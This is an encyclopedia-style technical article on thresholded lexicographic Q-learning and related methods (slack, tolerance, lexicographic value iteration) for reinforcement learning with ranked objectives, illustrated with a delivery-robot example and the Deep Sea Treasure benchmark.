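# Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning and other value-based methods for ranked objectives

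## Sequential decisions with ranked objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the standard form, the reward at each step is a single number. But many tasks have several goals, sometimes in a strict order of importance, such as safety before speed. Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ) is a method for such tasks. The agent estimates future reward separately for each objective, then goes through the objectives from most to least important, discarding the actions that are not good enough at each one. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed the first version in 1998. Later researchers have changed the learning rule and the definition of "good enough", and some now store the estimates in deep neural networks.

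For example, a delivery robot that carries parcels from a depot to a customer must avoid damage first and save time second.

### One reward

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (where the robot is and what it carries) and a set of actions (take the corridor, wait). A transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For example, driving through a busy corridor might lead to the next junction with probability 0.95 and to a collision with probability 0.05. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each transition, and a probability distribution determines the starting state. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

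The return is the sum of rewards from some step onwards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, delaying a reward by ten steps reduces its value to about 35% of the original. If every episode (one run from start to finish) is sure to end, as the robot's deliveries are, $\gamma$ can equal 1.

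Suppose for the moment that only time matters and that each minute costs a reward of −1. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return after the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The best Q-values that any policy can reach, $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

If the corridor takes the robot to a junction in 2 minutes, and the quickest way on from there takes 3, the Q-value of the corridor at the depot is −2 − 3 = −5.

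A robot that does not know $T$ or $R$ can learn these values from experience. In Q-learning, it corrects one estimate after each step by a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

Say the current estimate for the corridor is −7 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. One trip moves it to 0.9 × (−7) + 0.1 × (−5) = −6.8, and further trips bring it closer to −5.

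The update looks one step ahead and relies on a stored estimate for everything after that. This works because the best continuation from a state does not depend on how the robot reached it. Whether the robot took 2 minutes or 20 to reach the junction, that time adds the same amount to the total for every route onward, so it does not change which route is quickest. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) stresses that the Bellman equation depends on returns being additive in this way. It also restates the classical result that follows for a single reward, which is that some policy assigning one fixed action to each state is optimal wherever the robot starts.

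### Reward vectors

A multi-objective Markov decision process differs in one respect: each step yields a vector of rewards, one for each objective. Let the robot earn 1 on the first objective when it delivers an intact parcel and 0 otherwise, and −1 per minute on the second. The value of a policy is then a pair, the probability of intact delivery and minus the expected number of minutes. Three routes are open:

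- the ring road, with value (0.99, −20)
- the back corridor, with value (0.96, −16)
- the main hall, with value (0.90, −6)

The weakest way to compare such vectors is Pareto dominance. One vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. The back corridor would dominate a fourth route worth (0.90, −18) because it is both safer and faster. None of the three routes above dominates another. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021), value vectors in general have only a partial order, and choosing a best policy takes further information about priorities.

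Designers most often supply that information as weights. Let $w$ be the number of minutes that a full unit of probability is worth. The back corridor loses to the ring road whenever $w$ exceeds about 133, and to the main hall whenever $w$ is below about 167. Every $w$ meets at least one of these conditions, so no weighting puts the back corridor first, although nothing dominates it and a sensible manager might well prefer it. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) names this as the fundamental disadvantage of weighted sums, which miss every solution in a concave part of the Pareto front, the set of undominated policies.

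Lexicographic order uses a ranking of the objectives instead of weights. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give the standard definition: $u$ ranks above $v$ if, for some $k$, the two agree on the first $k-1$ entries and $u_k > v_k$. The first entry that differs determines the order, as in a dictionary. The robot's routes are therefore ranked ring road, back corridor, main hall, without comparing the minutes. The order is total, a property that *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) uses to define a best option when a learner chooses repeatedly among fixed alternatives with ranked objectives.

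No single score can reproduce this order over all possible values. If one did, then for each probability $p$ it would score $(p, -10)$ above $(p, -20)$, leaving an interval between the two scores. The intervals for different $p$ could not overlap, but there are uncountably many values of $p$ and the real line contains only countably many disjoint intervals. For a fixed list of routes, a large enough weight works, and any $w$ above 167 ranks the three routes lexicographically. But if a route worth (0.991, −25) is added, $w$ has to exceed 5,000 to put it first, so the designer would have to know the routes before choosing the weight.

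Shakerinava and colleagues trace the failure of single scores to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. A designer who considers a gamble with any chance of catastrophe worse than every safe one has to reject the axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that such preferences need exactly two ranked numbers, the first of which tracks the probability of safety.

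They also prove that a strict lexicographic order keeps much of the convenience of a single reward. In a finite problem with suitable discounting, some policy with one fixed action per state is still optimal from every starting point, and the agent can find it by choosing greedily from the lexicographically best Q-values. They rely on an assumption they call memorylessness, which restates the argument about the junction in terms of preferences. Under this assumption, an event that has already happened either leaves the ranking of possible futures unchanged or ends the episode, after which the future no longer matters.

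### Thresholds and satisficing

Under strict priority, the second objective counts only when the first is exactly tied, so a route with an intact-delivery probability of 0.9901 beats one with 0.9900 even if it takes all day. Shakerinava and colleagues restrict lexicographic objectives to settings where no trade-off is acceptable, and concede that such settings may be less common in practice.

A threshold softens the order. The designer fixes a level $\tau_i$ for each objective except the last, and all values above that level count as equally good. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define the comparison through clipped values, $\min(v_i, \tau_i)$. Under their definition $u$ ranks above $v$ if the clipped $u$ is lexicographically higher than the clipped $v$, with the last objective left unclipped. The outcome for the robot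 depends on where the designer sets the threshold on intact delivery:

| Threshold | Clipped values (ring road, back corridor, main hall) | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.99, 0.96, 0.90 | ring road, back corridor, main hall |
| 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 | back corridor, ring road, main hall |
| 0.85 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | main hall, back corridor, ring road |

With a safety threshold of 1.00, no route reaches the threshold, so the order is strictly lexicographic. At 0.95, two routes tie on safety and the agent takes the faster one, the choice that no weighting could produce. At 0.85, all three routes tie on safety, so only time matters.

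A threshold turns strict priority into what Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means seeking a level that is good enough instead of the maximum. Below the threshold, the primary objective decides everything, so a 0.001 increase in the probability of intact delivery outweighs any number of minutes saved. Above it, further safety adds no value and the next objective decides. The ranking can therefore change abruptly at the threshold. With the threshold at 0.95, raising the main hall's probability of intact delivery from 0.949 to 0.951 moves it from last place to first.

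An agent can use action filtering to apply the same comparison to the actions available in a state. In the procedure described in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), the agent takes each objective in turn and keeps the remaining actions whose Q-values reach the threshold. If none do, it keeps those with the highest Q-value. TLQ combines this filter with a learning rule for each objective.

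Clipping conflicts with the Bellman equation. If the threshold is 8 and a journey has two stages that earn 5 each, the total of 10 exceeds the threshold even though neither stage reaches it alone. Whether the robot needs to earn more on the second stage depends on what it earned on the first, so the best continuation may not depend on the state alone. Tercan and Prabhu state that the Bellman optimality equation does not hold for thresholded problems and that TLQ therefore lacks the guarantees of Q-learning. This does not contradict the theorem of Shakerinava and colleagues, which covers problems with a strict order and no thresholds.

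### Threshold, slack and tolerance

A threshold is a fixed level, while slack is a permitted loss relative to the best attainable value. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a traveller, for whom "in 30 minutes" is a threshold and "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is a slack.

On a dry day, a threshold of 0.95 and a slack of 0.04 below the best route's 0.99 both admit the ring road and the back corridor, so the robot takes the corridor either way. If rain lowers every probability by 0.05, to 0.94, 0.91 and 0.85, no route reaches the threshold, and a robot using the threshold takes the ring road, a 20-minute trip. With slack, the cut-off falls to 0.90, both routes qualify, and the robot still takes the corridor. A threshold therefore suits an owner who knows what level of safety is enough, while slack suits one who knows only how much safety to give up.

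A suitable threshold can be hard to choose. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* acknowledges that the choice "may be somewhat arbitrary". *LPPG-RL* (2025) says that the thresholds in earlier methods that adjust the policy directly depend on the scale of the rewards, so designers need prior knowledge and repeated tuning.

A tolerance has the same formula as a slack, but its purpose is to allow for estimation error, not to give up some of a higher-ranked objective. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, keep every action whose Q-value is within a small positive distance of the best remaining one. Suppose two routes are equally safe, but the robot has learned safety estimates of 0.9903 and 0.9898 for them. Without a tolerance, it would choose the first route only because of estimation error. With a tolerance of 0.001,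 it keeps both routes and chooses the faster one.

The literature does not clearly distinguish the terms. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) calls the same quantity both a "tolerance" and a "small slack parameter". Symbols also overlap. Tercan and Prabhu use $\tau$ for the threshold, while Skalse and colleagues use it for the tolerance.

### Average outcomes and single outcomes

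When outcomes are random, the designer must also choose whether to apply the threshold to the average return over many episodes or to the return of each episode. Let $u$ be the preference and $\mathbf{G}$ the vector of returns. The literature calls the first choice scalarised expected return (SER), $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$, which applies the preference to the average return. The second is expected scalarised return (ESR), $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$, which applies the preference to each episode's return and then averages the results. The two are equal when $u$ is a weighted sum but can differ when $u$ involves a threshold.

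Suppose the robot carries ten parcels per round and the threshold is 8 intact parcels. On the first route, either 10 or 6 parcels arrive intact, with equal probability, and the round takes 30 minutes. On the second, 8 always arrive intact, and the round takes 40 minutes. Under SER, the first route averages 8, so both routes meet the threshold and the faster first route is preferred. Under ESR, each result is clipped at 8 before averaging, so the two surplus parcels in a good round don't make up for a bad one. The first route then averages only 7, and the second is preferred. In general, $\mathbb{E}[\min(G,\tau)]$ is never greater than $\min(\mathbb{E}[G],\tau)$.

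The criteria can also rank options differently under other non-linear preferences. Roijers and colleagues multiply two objectives and compare a guaranteed (1, 1) with an even gamble between (3, 0) and (0, 3). The gamble's average is (1.5, 1.5), whose product of 2.25 is greater than 1, but both of its outcomes have a product of 0.

A threshold on a probability makes sense under SER but not under ESR. A single parcel either arrives intact or does not, so its return is 1 or 0. ESR clips each return before averaging, so with a threshold of 0.95 the result is 0.95 times the probability of success, and the robot maximises safety as if there were no threshold. The requirement Ding and colleagues use in their experiments, at least an 88% probability of success, applies to the average return and therefore belongs to SER.

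Comparing policies by their averages can also favor odd ones. If the robot picks the ring road with probability 5/9 and the main hall with probability 4/9, it delivers 95% of parcels intact in just under 14 minutes on average. This beats the back corridor under SER, but customers whose parcels cross the main hall still face a 10% risk of damage. Hayes and colleagues note that random policies can be strictly better than deterministic ones when there are several objectives, but that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine.

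Their rule of thumb is to ask who experiences the outcome, and how often. SER fits a commuter with a flexible employer, who can offset late days with early ones, but a commuter who is fined for each late arrival needs ESR. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, add a third option, which applies the preference to the reward at each step. This fits cases such as collisions where harm grows faster than the force of the impact. They argue that one problem can call for all three. Their example is scheduling work for people who handle toxic substances, where a high dose in one day, the total over a month and the average over years each cause separate harm. A schedule that is optimal by one criterion need not be optimal by another.

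## Q-learning with a threshold on each objective

TLQ combines a rule for choosing actions with a rule for learning values, and the two have separate origins. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the action rule to Waltz, who proposed "hierarchical optimization criteria" for problems with several goals. The learning rule comes from dynamic programming, which builds the best long plan out of the best shorter ones. Mitten (1964) and Sobel (1975) studied dynamic programming for planners who have only a preference order over partial plans. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, cited both and extended the approach to agents that learn.

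### The 1998 paper

The main example in Gábor and colleagues' paper is a hungry ass standing midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other, so an ass that will not risk any theft stays where it is and starves. Gábor and colleagues rank the ass's two goals. It must first eat enough to stay alive, and should then lose as little food as possible to thieves. Food beyond the survival level adds nothing, so they use that level as a threshold and clip each policy's value for the first goal at it.

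Their central theorem covers finite problems in which a total order ranks the value vectors. If repeated updates converge to a unique solution of the Bellman optimality equation, and a few technical conditions hold, then this solution is the value of the best policy among those with one fixed action per state, and an agent that acts greedily on it is optimal. They argue that lexicographic order satisfies these conditions if the new estimate for each objective depends only on the old estimates for that objective.

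The usual convergence proof for a single reward relies on every round of updates bringing any two sets of estimates closer together. This can fail with ranked objectives, because a tiny change in the first estimate can switch the best action and so change the second estimate by a large amount. Gábor and colleagues therefore take the objectives one at a time. The first behaves like an ordinary reward, so its estimates converge. Once the set of best actions on the first objective has settled, the second is an ordinary problem restricted to those actions, and so on down the ranking.

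This argument assumes that the set settles on all the true ties, which may not happen. Two actions can approach the same value on the first objective at different speeds, so that one stays ahead at every step of learning. The agent then never compares them on the second objective. A small tolerance, like the one Skalse and colleagues use, avoids this.

Thresholds need a further step, since the clipped value of a policy does not satisfy a Bellman equation. Gábor and colleagues replace it with the solution $\hat v$ of an equation that clips at every state:

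$$\hat v(s) = \min\left(\tau,\; R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,\hat v(s')\right)$$

Gábor and colleagues show that, for non-negative rewards, $\hat v$ never exceeds the true clipped value, so a policy meets the threshold whenever $\hat v$ reaches it. But a policy can also meet the threshold when $\hat v$ falls short. In the earlier example of a ten-parcel round, the first route's average of 8 meets the threshold, but the equation clips the good outcome before averaging, which gives only 7. The theorem applies to this substitute problem, and they concede that the approximation may lose the optimal solutions of the original one. They revised the paper in 2004 because a reader had found a problem with how the first version removed the constraint.

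They then give a Q-learning rule for two ranked objectives that has no threshold. The Q-value for the first objective follows the ordinary update. The update for the second takes its maximum over only the next state's actions that are exactly best on the first objective.

Gábor and colleagues tested the ranking on tic-tac-toe, where the learner's first objective was to win or draw and its second was to finish quickly. The learner estimated a model of the game and planned with it, so the tests involved neither Q-learning nor thresholds. They trained it against five opponents, ranging from perfect to random, and then searched the game tree to find the share of reachable endings that were wins or draws. The share was between 85% and 100% with two objectives, and between 73% and 76% for a learner whose only objective was to win or draw. Most of this advantage came from exploration. Estimates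 of game length started at zero, so untried moves looked fast and the learner tried them. When the single-objective learner used a standard exploration strategy, it did about as well.

### One step of the algorithm

The method now known as TLQ puts the clipped equation and the restricted maximum into one learning rule. Let there be $K$ objectives, with thresholds $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_{K-1}$ and no threshold on the last, which amounts to $\tau_K = \infty$. The agent keeps one table of Q-values for each objective and repeats four steps:

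1. In state $s$, it starts with the set $A_0(s)$ of all actions. For each objective in turn, it keeps the actions with the highest clipped Q-value:
$$A_i(s) = \left\{a \in A_{i-1}(s) : \min(\tau_i, Q_i(s,a)) = \max_{b \in A_{i-1}(s)} \min(\tau_i, Q_i(s,b))\right\}$$
2. It takes an action from the final set $A_K(s)$, or occasionally a random one in order to explore.
3. It observes the next state $s'$ and one reward $r_i$ for each objective, and filters the actions available in $s'$ in the same way.
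4. It updates each table, using only the next actions that the more important objectives allow:
$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha \min\left(\tau_i,\; r_i + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s')} Q_i(s',a')\right)$$

The formula in step 1 is the action filtering described earlier, since all actions that reach the threshold tie at the clipped value $\tau_i$.

Suppose the delivery robot is at a loading bay with ten parcels and the same three routes to choose from. A supervisor counts the intact parcels at the end of the round, so the reward on the first objective is 0 until then. The threshold is 8 parcels, and there is no discounting.

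| Action at the loading bay | Expected intact parcels | Clipped at 8 | Minus expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 9.5 | 8 | −40 |
| Back corridor | 8.6 | 8 | −30 |
| Main hall | 7.2 | 7.2 | −12 |

The first objective rules out the main hall. The other two routes tie at 8 on that objective, so the second objective breaks the tie and the robot takes the back corridor. Under strict priority, it would have taken the ring road.

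Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and the robot has just reached the bay after a 4-minute drive from the depot. Its old estimates for that drive are 7 parcels and −40 minutes. The target for the first objective is min(8, 0 + 8) = 8, so the estimate rises to 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 7.1. For the second objective, the better of the two remaining routes has a value of −30, so the target is −4 − 30 = −34 and the estimate rises to −39.4.

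If the robot took the second maximum over all three routes, it would use the main hall's −12 and move the estimate to −37.6. It would then credit the drive with a fast continuation it will never choose. Gábor and colleagues warn against this error in their own rule. Tercan and Prabhu give the same reason for not learning each objective independently.

The ranking also determines what the agent should do when it cannot satisfy every requirement. *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan, 2022) gives the example of a car that has the right of way at a junction where another driver fails to yield. The car should wait, because safety ranks above the traffic rules and both rank above comfort.

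The objectives interact only through the sets of acceptable actions. As Li and Czarnecki point out, a designer can therefore replace one of the learned tables with a hand-written rule, as long as the rule returns a set of actions. Li and Czarnecki also use these sets to guide exploration. The agent picks one objective to explore, then tries a random action that all the more important objectives accept. A robot exploring for speed at the loading bay would try the ring road and the back corridor but not the main hall. This protects the parcels only to the extent that the first table is accurate.

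### Where the clipping happens

Later papers disagree about how much of this algorithm dates from 1998. Li and Czarnecki, Tercan and Prabhu, and *gTLO* (2022), which presents a deep-learning variant, credit Gábor and colleagues with an update on clipped values. Skalse and colleagues instead describe the 1998 algorithm as their own method with the tolerance set to zero.

The revised text of the 1998 paper partly supports each account. The planning equation for the ass includes the clipping, but the Q-learning rule in the next section keeps only exact maximisers, as Skalse and colleagues say. Gábor and colleagues did not write out a clipped Q-learning rule, but their general framework allows one, and inserting the ass's equation into it gives the update in step 4.

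Vamplew and colleagues used a different version in 2011, in which the agent stores unclipped Q-values and clips them only when it compares actions. *gTLO* also describes this version. The agent computes $\min(Q_i, \tau_i)$ for every action, then selects an action that no other action beats in the thresholded order. Step 1 stays the same, and step 4 no longer takes the minimum.

The two versions choose the same actions if transitions are deterministic, rewards on the thresholded objectives are never negative and there is no discounting. Otherwise they can differ. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, 9.5 parcels one step later are worth 8.55 now, which is above the threshold of 8. An agent that clipped the later value to 8 calculates 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is below the threshold. Negative rewards have a similar effect, because clipping removes the surplus that would have covered the loss.

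Storing unclipped values also lets a designer change $\tau_1$ without relearning the first table, because that table does not depend on the threshold. The tables below it must still be retrained. Li and Czarnecki prefer unclipped values too, mainly because clipping noisy estimates biases them downwards.

In both versions, the first Q-value measures the best result still attainable on the first objective, not what the agent will actually obtain. The robot's unclipped table gives the loading bay a value of 9.5 parcels, but the robot takes the corridor and can expect 8.6. Neither version tracks rewards already received, which causes problems when an objective gives rewards before the episode ends.

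### Why weights do not replace thresholds

A weighted sum would be simpler, since the agent could add up its weighted rewards and run ordinary Q-learning. A large enough weight on the first objective gives it strict priority, as it did for the fixed list of routes, because a finite problem has finitely many policies with one fixed action per state. Let $\delta$ be the smallest non-zero difference between two such policies on the first objective, and $D$ the largest difference on the second. Any weight above $D/\delta$ on the first objective then ranks all these policies lexicographically.

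But $\delta$ and $D$ depend on values that the agent has not yet learned, and there can be very many policies to compare. The ass has three positions and two plates that are each full or empty, which makes 12 states. With three actions in each state, there are $3^{12}$ = 531,441 policies.

No weight, however large, can reproduce a threshold. With a threshold of 8, a ninth intact parcel adds no value, but a weighted sum values it as highly as the eighth. TLQ selects the back corridor at the loading bay, but again no weighting ranks it first, because a parcel would have to be worth both less than about 11 minutes and more than about 13. In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) concluded that the common practice of reducing rewards to one number is fundamentally limited as a way to find Pareto-optimal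 policies. They argued for systems that return a set of solutions approximating the whole Pareto front.

Gábor and colleagues said they did not want to argue against weights. They cite a result of Feinberg and Schwartz (1995) that every Pareto-optimal policy for discounted rewards is optimal for some choice of weights. This result is compatible with the objection from Ding and colleagues, despite appearing to contradict it, because their objection is about deterministic policies. If the agent may randomise, mixtures of policies fill in the concave parts of the Pareto front.

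One example is the earlier random choice between the ring road and the main hall, which delivers 95% of single parcels intact. The weight that makes this mixture optimal is 14/0.09, or about 156 minutes per unit of probability. But at that weight the ring road, the main hall and every mixture of the two have the same score, so a learner still needs the threshold to select the mixture that reaches 95%.

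### Deep Sea Treasure

Researchers usually compare the two approaches on small grid worlds. The best known is Deep Sea Treasure, which Vamplew and colleagues designed. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) describes an agent that steers a submarine with two objectives, to find a valuable treasure and to take as little time as possible. The treasure reward is 0 on every step until the submarine reaches a treasure, when it equals that treasure's value.

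A small version might have three treasures, worth 1, 50 and 124, at distances of 1, 14 and 19 moves. If the designer values one unit of treasure at $w$ moves, the middle treasure scores higher than the nearest one only if $w$ is above 13/49 (about 0.27), and higher than the farthest only if $w$ is below 5/74 (about 0.07). No weight satisfies both conditions, so an agent that maximizes a weighted sum always goes for the nearest or the farthest treasure.

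TLQ reaches the middle treasure with a threshold of 50 on treasure value. At the start, a move onto the nearest treasure would end the episode with a value of 1, so the filter removes it. The other moves leave a treasure worth at least 50 within reach, so they all tie at the clipped value of 50. The agent breaks the tie by choosing the fastest route to a treasure that meets the threshold, which takes 14 moves. Any threshold above 1 and up to 50 gives the same result, and a higher threshold sends the submarine to the farthest treasure.

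The method works here because the agent receives treasure only at the end of the episode and every move is deterministic. If the agent can reach the threshold from its current state, each action the filter keeps leads to a state from which it still can. This remains true until the episode ends, so the final treasure is worth at least 50.

The 2011 experiments compared TLQ with weighted-sum Q-learning on three grid worlds whose Pareto fronts had different shapes. Tercan reports that Vamplew and colleagues examined how well each algorithm found solutions on different parts of the front, to indicate how many different user preferences it could serve. TLQ did significantly better when the whole front was concave or most solutions lay on concave parts. Weighted sums did better when the agent also received rewards before the end of an episode. Tercan attributes this to TLQ's inability to account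 for rewards already received.

In a follow-up, *An Empirical Comparison of Two Common Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Issabekov and Vamplew, 2012) tested the two most common algorithms at the time on benchmark problems with known properties. It too found that identifiable features of a problem affect how well each algorithm performs. So the choice between thresholds and weights should depend on the shape of the front and the timing of the rewards.

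Success on Deep Sea Treasure is limited evidence that a method will work elsewhere. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, prove several properties of the original task and judge it quite basic and not always representative of practical problems. The task also suits TLQ unusually well because its Pareto front is concave, it gives a single treasure reward at the end, and it has no randomness.

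### Choosing the thresholds

The simplest way to set a threshold is to convert an outside requirement into the units of the return. Gábor and colleagues divide the amount of food the ass needs per step by $1-\gamma$ to get a threshold for the discounted total. If the ass has to eat on one step in five and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the threshold is 0.2/0.01 = 20. For collisions, Li and Czarnecki consider a reward of −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, with a threshold between −1 and 0. Without discounting, a threshold of −0.05 means the designer accepts a 5% chance of a crash.

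A designer without such a requirement can train the agent at several thresholds and choose among the resulting policies. In the small treasure problem, thresholds of 1, 50 and 124 produce all three solutions. The number of training runs grows quickly with more objectives, because $K$ objectives need $K-1$ thresholds. With four objectives, trying five levels for each of the three thresholds takes 125 runs.

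Hayes, Howley and Mannion (2020) faced a larger version of this problem, with several agents that learn together. If each of ten agents ranks three objectives, the designer must set twenty thresholds. Tercan describes their solution as a dynamic threshold, which the algorithm recalculates during training from the results so far. For instance, it can set the threshold at 90% of the highest value the agent has achieved.

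Suppose the robot's best result so far is 9 intact parcels. The threshold is then 8.1, and the back corridor, with 8.6, is acceptable. If the robot later achieves 9.6, the threshold rises to 8.64 and the corridor is no longer acceptable, although the corridor itself hasn't changed. The lower-ranked tables then have to adjust to a new set of acceptable actions while the agent is still learning.

The 90% rule can also set the threshold too high when outcomes are random or returns are negative. If the best result comes from one lucky episode, the threshold can be higher than any policy's average return. If the best result is −20, the threshold is −18, which the agent has never reached, so the filter falls back on the single best action. Subtracting a fixed amount from the best result avoids the problem with negative returns.

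## Slack measured from the best attainable value

Slack is measured from the best value that any policy can achieve, whereas a dynamic threshold depends on the best result the agent has achieved so far. One lucky episode therefore cannot raise a slack-based cut-off to an unattainable level, but a planner has to calculate the best value before it can apply the slack.

Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, argue that in some problems a permitted loss is easier to specify than a fixed limit. The traveller in the earlier example may know that a 20% delay is acceptable without having a set arrival time. A hard limit chosen without knowing what is attainable may leave the planner with no solution, whereas slack always admits at least the best policy.

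### Rankings that depend on the state

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) builds slack into a planning model, the lexicographic Markov decision process. Mouaddib had used a strict order for path planning in 2004. The 2015 paper calls such an order too rigid because it rules out accepting a minimal risk even for a large saving in cost. The new model gives each objective $i$ a slack $\delta_i \ge 0$, the total loss the designer accepts on that objective. Setting every slack to zero restores the strict order.

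The designer can also divide the states into regions and rank the objectives separately in each one. In the paper's main example, a car can drive itself on main roads but needs a human driver elsewhere. While the driver is alert, travel time ranks first, with some slack so that the car can favour roads where it drives itself. Once the driver is tired, avoiding manual driving ranks first, with no slack. Each objective has a single slack that applies in every region. For example, the designer might set 10 seconds for travel time and zero for avoiding manual driving.

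In a finite problem, a large enough weight can reproduce a single strict order, but this stops working when the order varies. Wray and colleagues construct a four-state problem in which the lexicographic policy is to stay put in every state. Staying is optimal under a weighted sum only if the first objective's weight is exactly 1/3 in two of the states and exactly 2/3 in the other two. No single weighting therefore gives this policy, even though every slack is zero.

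### Lexicographic value iteration

Wray and colleagues solve these problems with lexicographic value iteration (LVI). Ordinary value iteration starts from arbitrary values and applies the Bellman optimality equation to every state until the values stop changing. Unlike Q-learning, it needs to know the transition probabilities and rewards in advance. With a single region, LVI proceeds as follows:

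1. It solves the first objective as an ordinary problem with one reward, using all the actions.
2. In each state, it keeps the actions whose Q-value is within a local slack $\eta_1$ of the best.
3. It solves the second objective, choosing only among the actions it has kept.
4. It filters those actions with $\eta_2$, solves the third objective, and continues down the ranking. On the last objective it takes the best remaining action.

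In the notation used for TLQ, $A_0(s)$ contains all the actions, and for each objective in turn

$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\right], \qquad V_i(s) = \max_{a \in A_{i-1}(s)} Q_i(s,a)$$

$$A_i(s) = \left\{a \in A_{i-1}(s) : V_i(s) - Q_i(s,a) \le \eta_i\right\}$$

From the loading bay, the delivery robot's expected number of intact parcels is 9.5 by the ring road, 8.6 by the back corridor and 7.2 by the main hall. A local slack of 1 parcel, measured from the best value of 9.5, sets the cut-off at 8.5. This rules out the main hall, and the robot takes the back corridor because it is faster than the ring road. Any slack on the second objective would be measured from the corridor's 30 minutes, not the main hall's 12, because the main hall has already been ruled out.

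With a single region, LVI converges to a unique solution if $\gamma$ is below 1. The proof takes the objectives one at a time, as Gábor and colleagues did.

### How local losses add up

The local slack $\eta_i$ has to be smaller than the total slack $\delta_i$ because the robot can use the local slack more than once. Suppose the robot can drive from the depot to the loading bay in 4 minutes by a smooth road or in 1 minute by a bumpy shortcut that damages 0.9 parcels on average. There is no discounting, and the local slack is again 1 parcel.

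At the depot, the best attainable result is 9.5 parcels by the smooth road and 8.6 by the shortcut. Both qualify, so the robot takes the shortcut. At the bay, the best attainable result is now 8.6 parcels by the ring road and 7.7 by the back corridor. Both qualify again, so the robot takes the corridor. It delivers 7.7 parcels, 1.8 fewer than under the best policy, although neither choice lost more than 1. This happens because the filter measures each loss from the best value still attainable in the current state, so earlier losses don't count.

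Wray and colleagues calculate the worst case for a discounted problem. Let $V_i$ be the best value on objective $i$ and $V_i^{\pi}$ the value of the policy that LVI returns. The first action of that policy loses at most $\eta_i$, provided the robot acts as well as possible afterwards. But the second action may lose another $\eta_i$, which counts for $\gamma\eta_i$ at the start, and the third may lose $\gamma^2\eta_i$. Adding these up gives

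$$V_i(s) - V_i^{\pi}(s) \;\le\; \eta_i + \gamma\eta_i + \gamma^2\eta_i + \dots \;=\; \frac{\eta_i}{1-\gamma}$$

To keep the total loss within $\delta_i$, they therefore set $\eta_i = (1-\gamma)\,\delta_i$.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Local slack for a total slack of 1 | Largest total loss with a local slack of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

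The bound cannot be lower in general. Suppose a robot on an endless patrol earns 1 per step in one lane and 0.99 in another. At $\gamma = 0.99$, always using the first lane is worth 100 and always using the second is worth 99. Each step in the second lane loses 0.01, and the total discounted loss is exactly 1.

But most problems are not like the patrol. A robot might have only one possible detour, which occurs once and reduces the first objective by 0.5. With a total slack of 1, the designer would accept it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, LVI rejects it because 0.5 is more than 0.01, however much the detour would improve the second objective. Miura and colleagues therefore say that LVI overconstrains the available actions and that its results can be arbitrarily worse than an optimal policy.

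Wray and colleagues suggest relaxing the bound in practice. Tercan and Prabhu consider the guaranteed slacks generally too tight to express what users want. They cite Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, who reformulated the problem with constraints and found that LVI can still be useful without the guarantee.

A larger local slack can keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. Suppose a robot's primary objective is to finish quickly, with a reward of −1 per minute, and the fastest route takes 20 minutes. At $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting for a minute before setting off lowers the discounted return by about 0.82, so a local slack of 1 always permits waiting. If the second objective favours waiting, for example to save battery, the robot never leaves. Similar losses can trap an agent in a maze.

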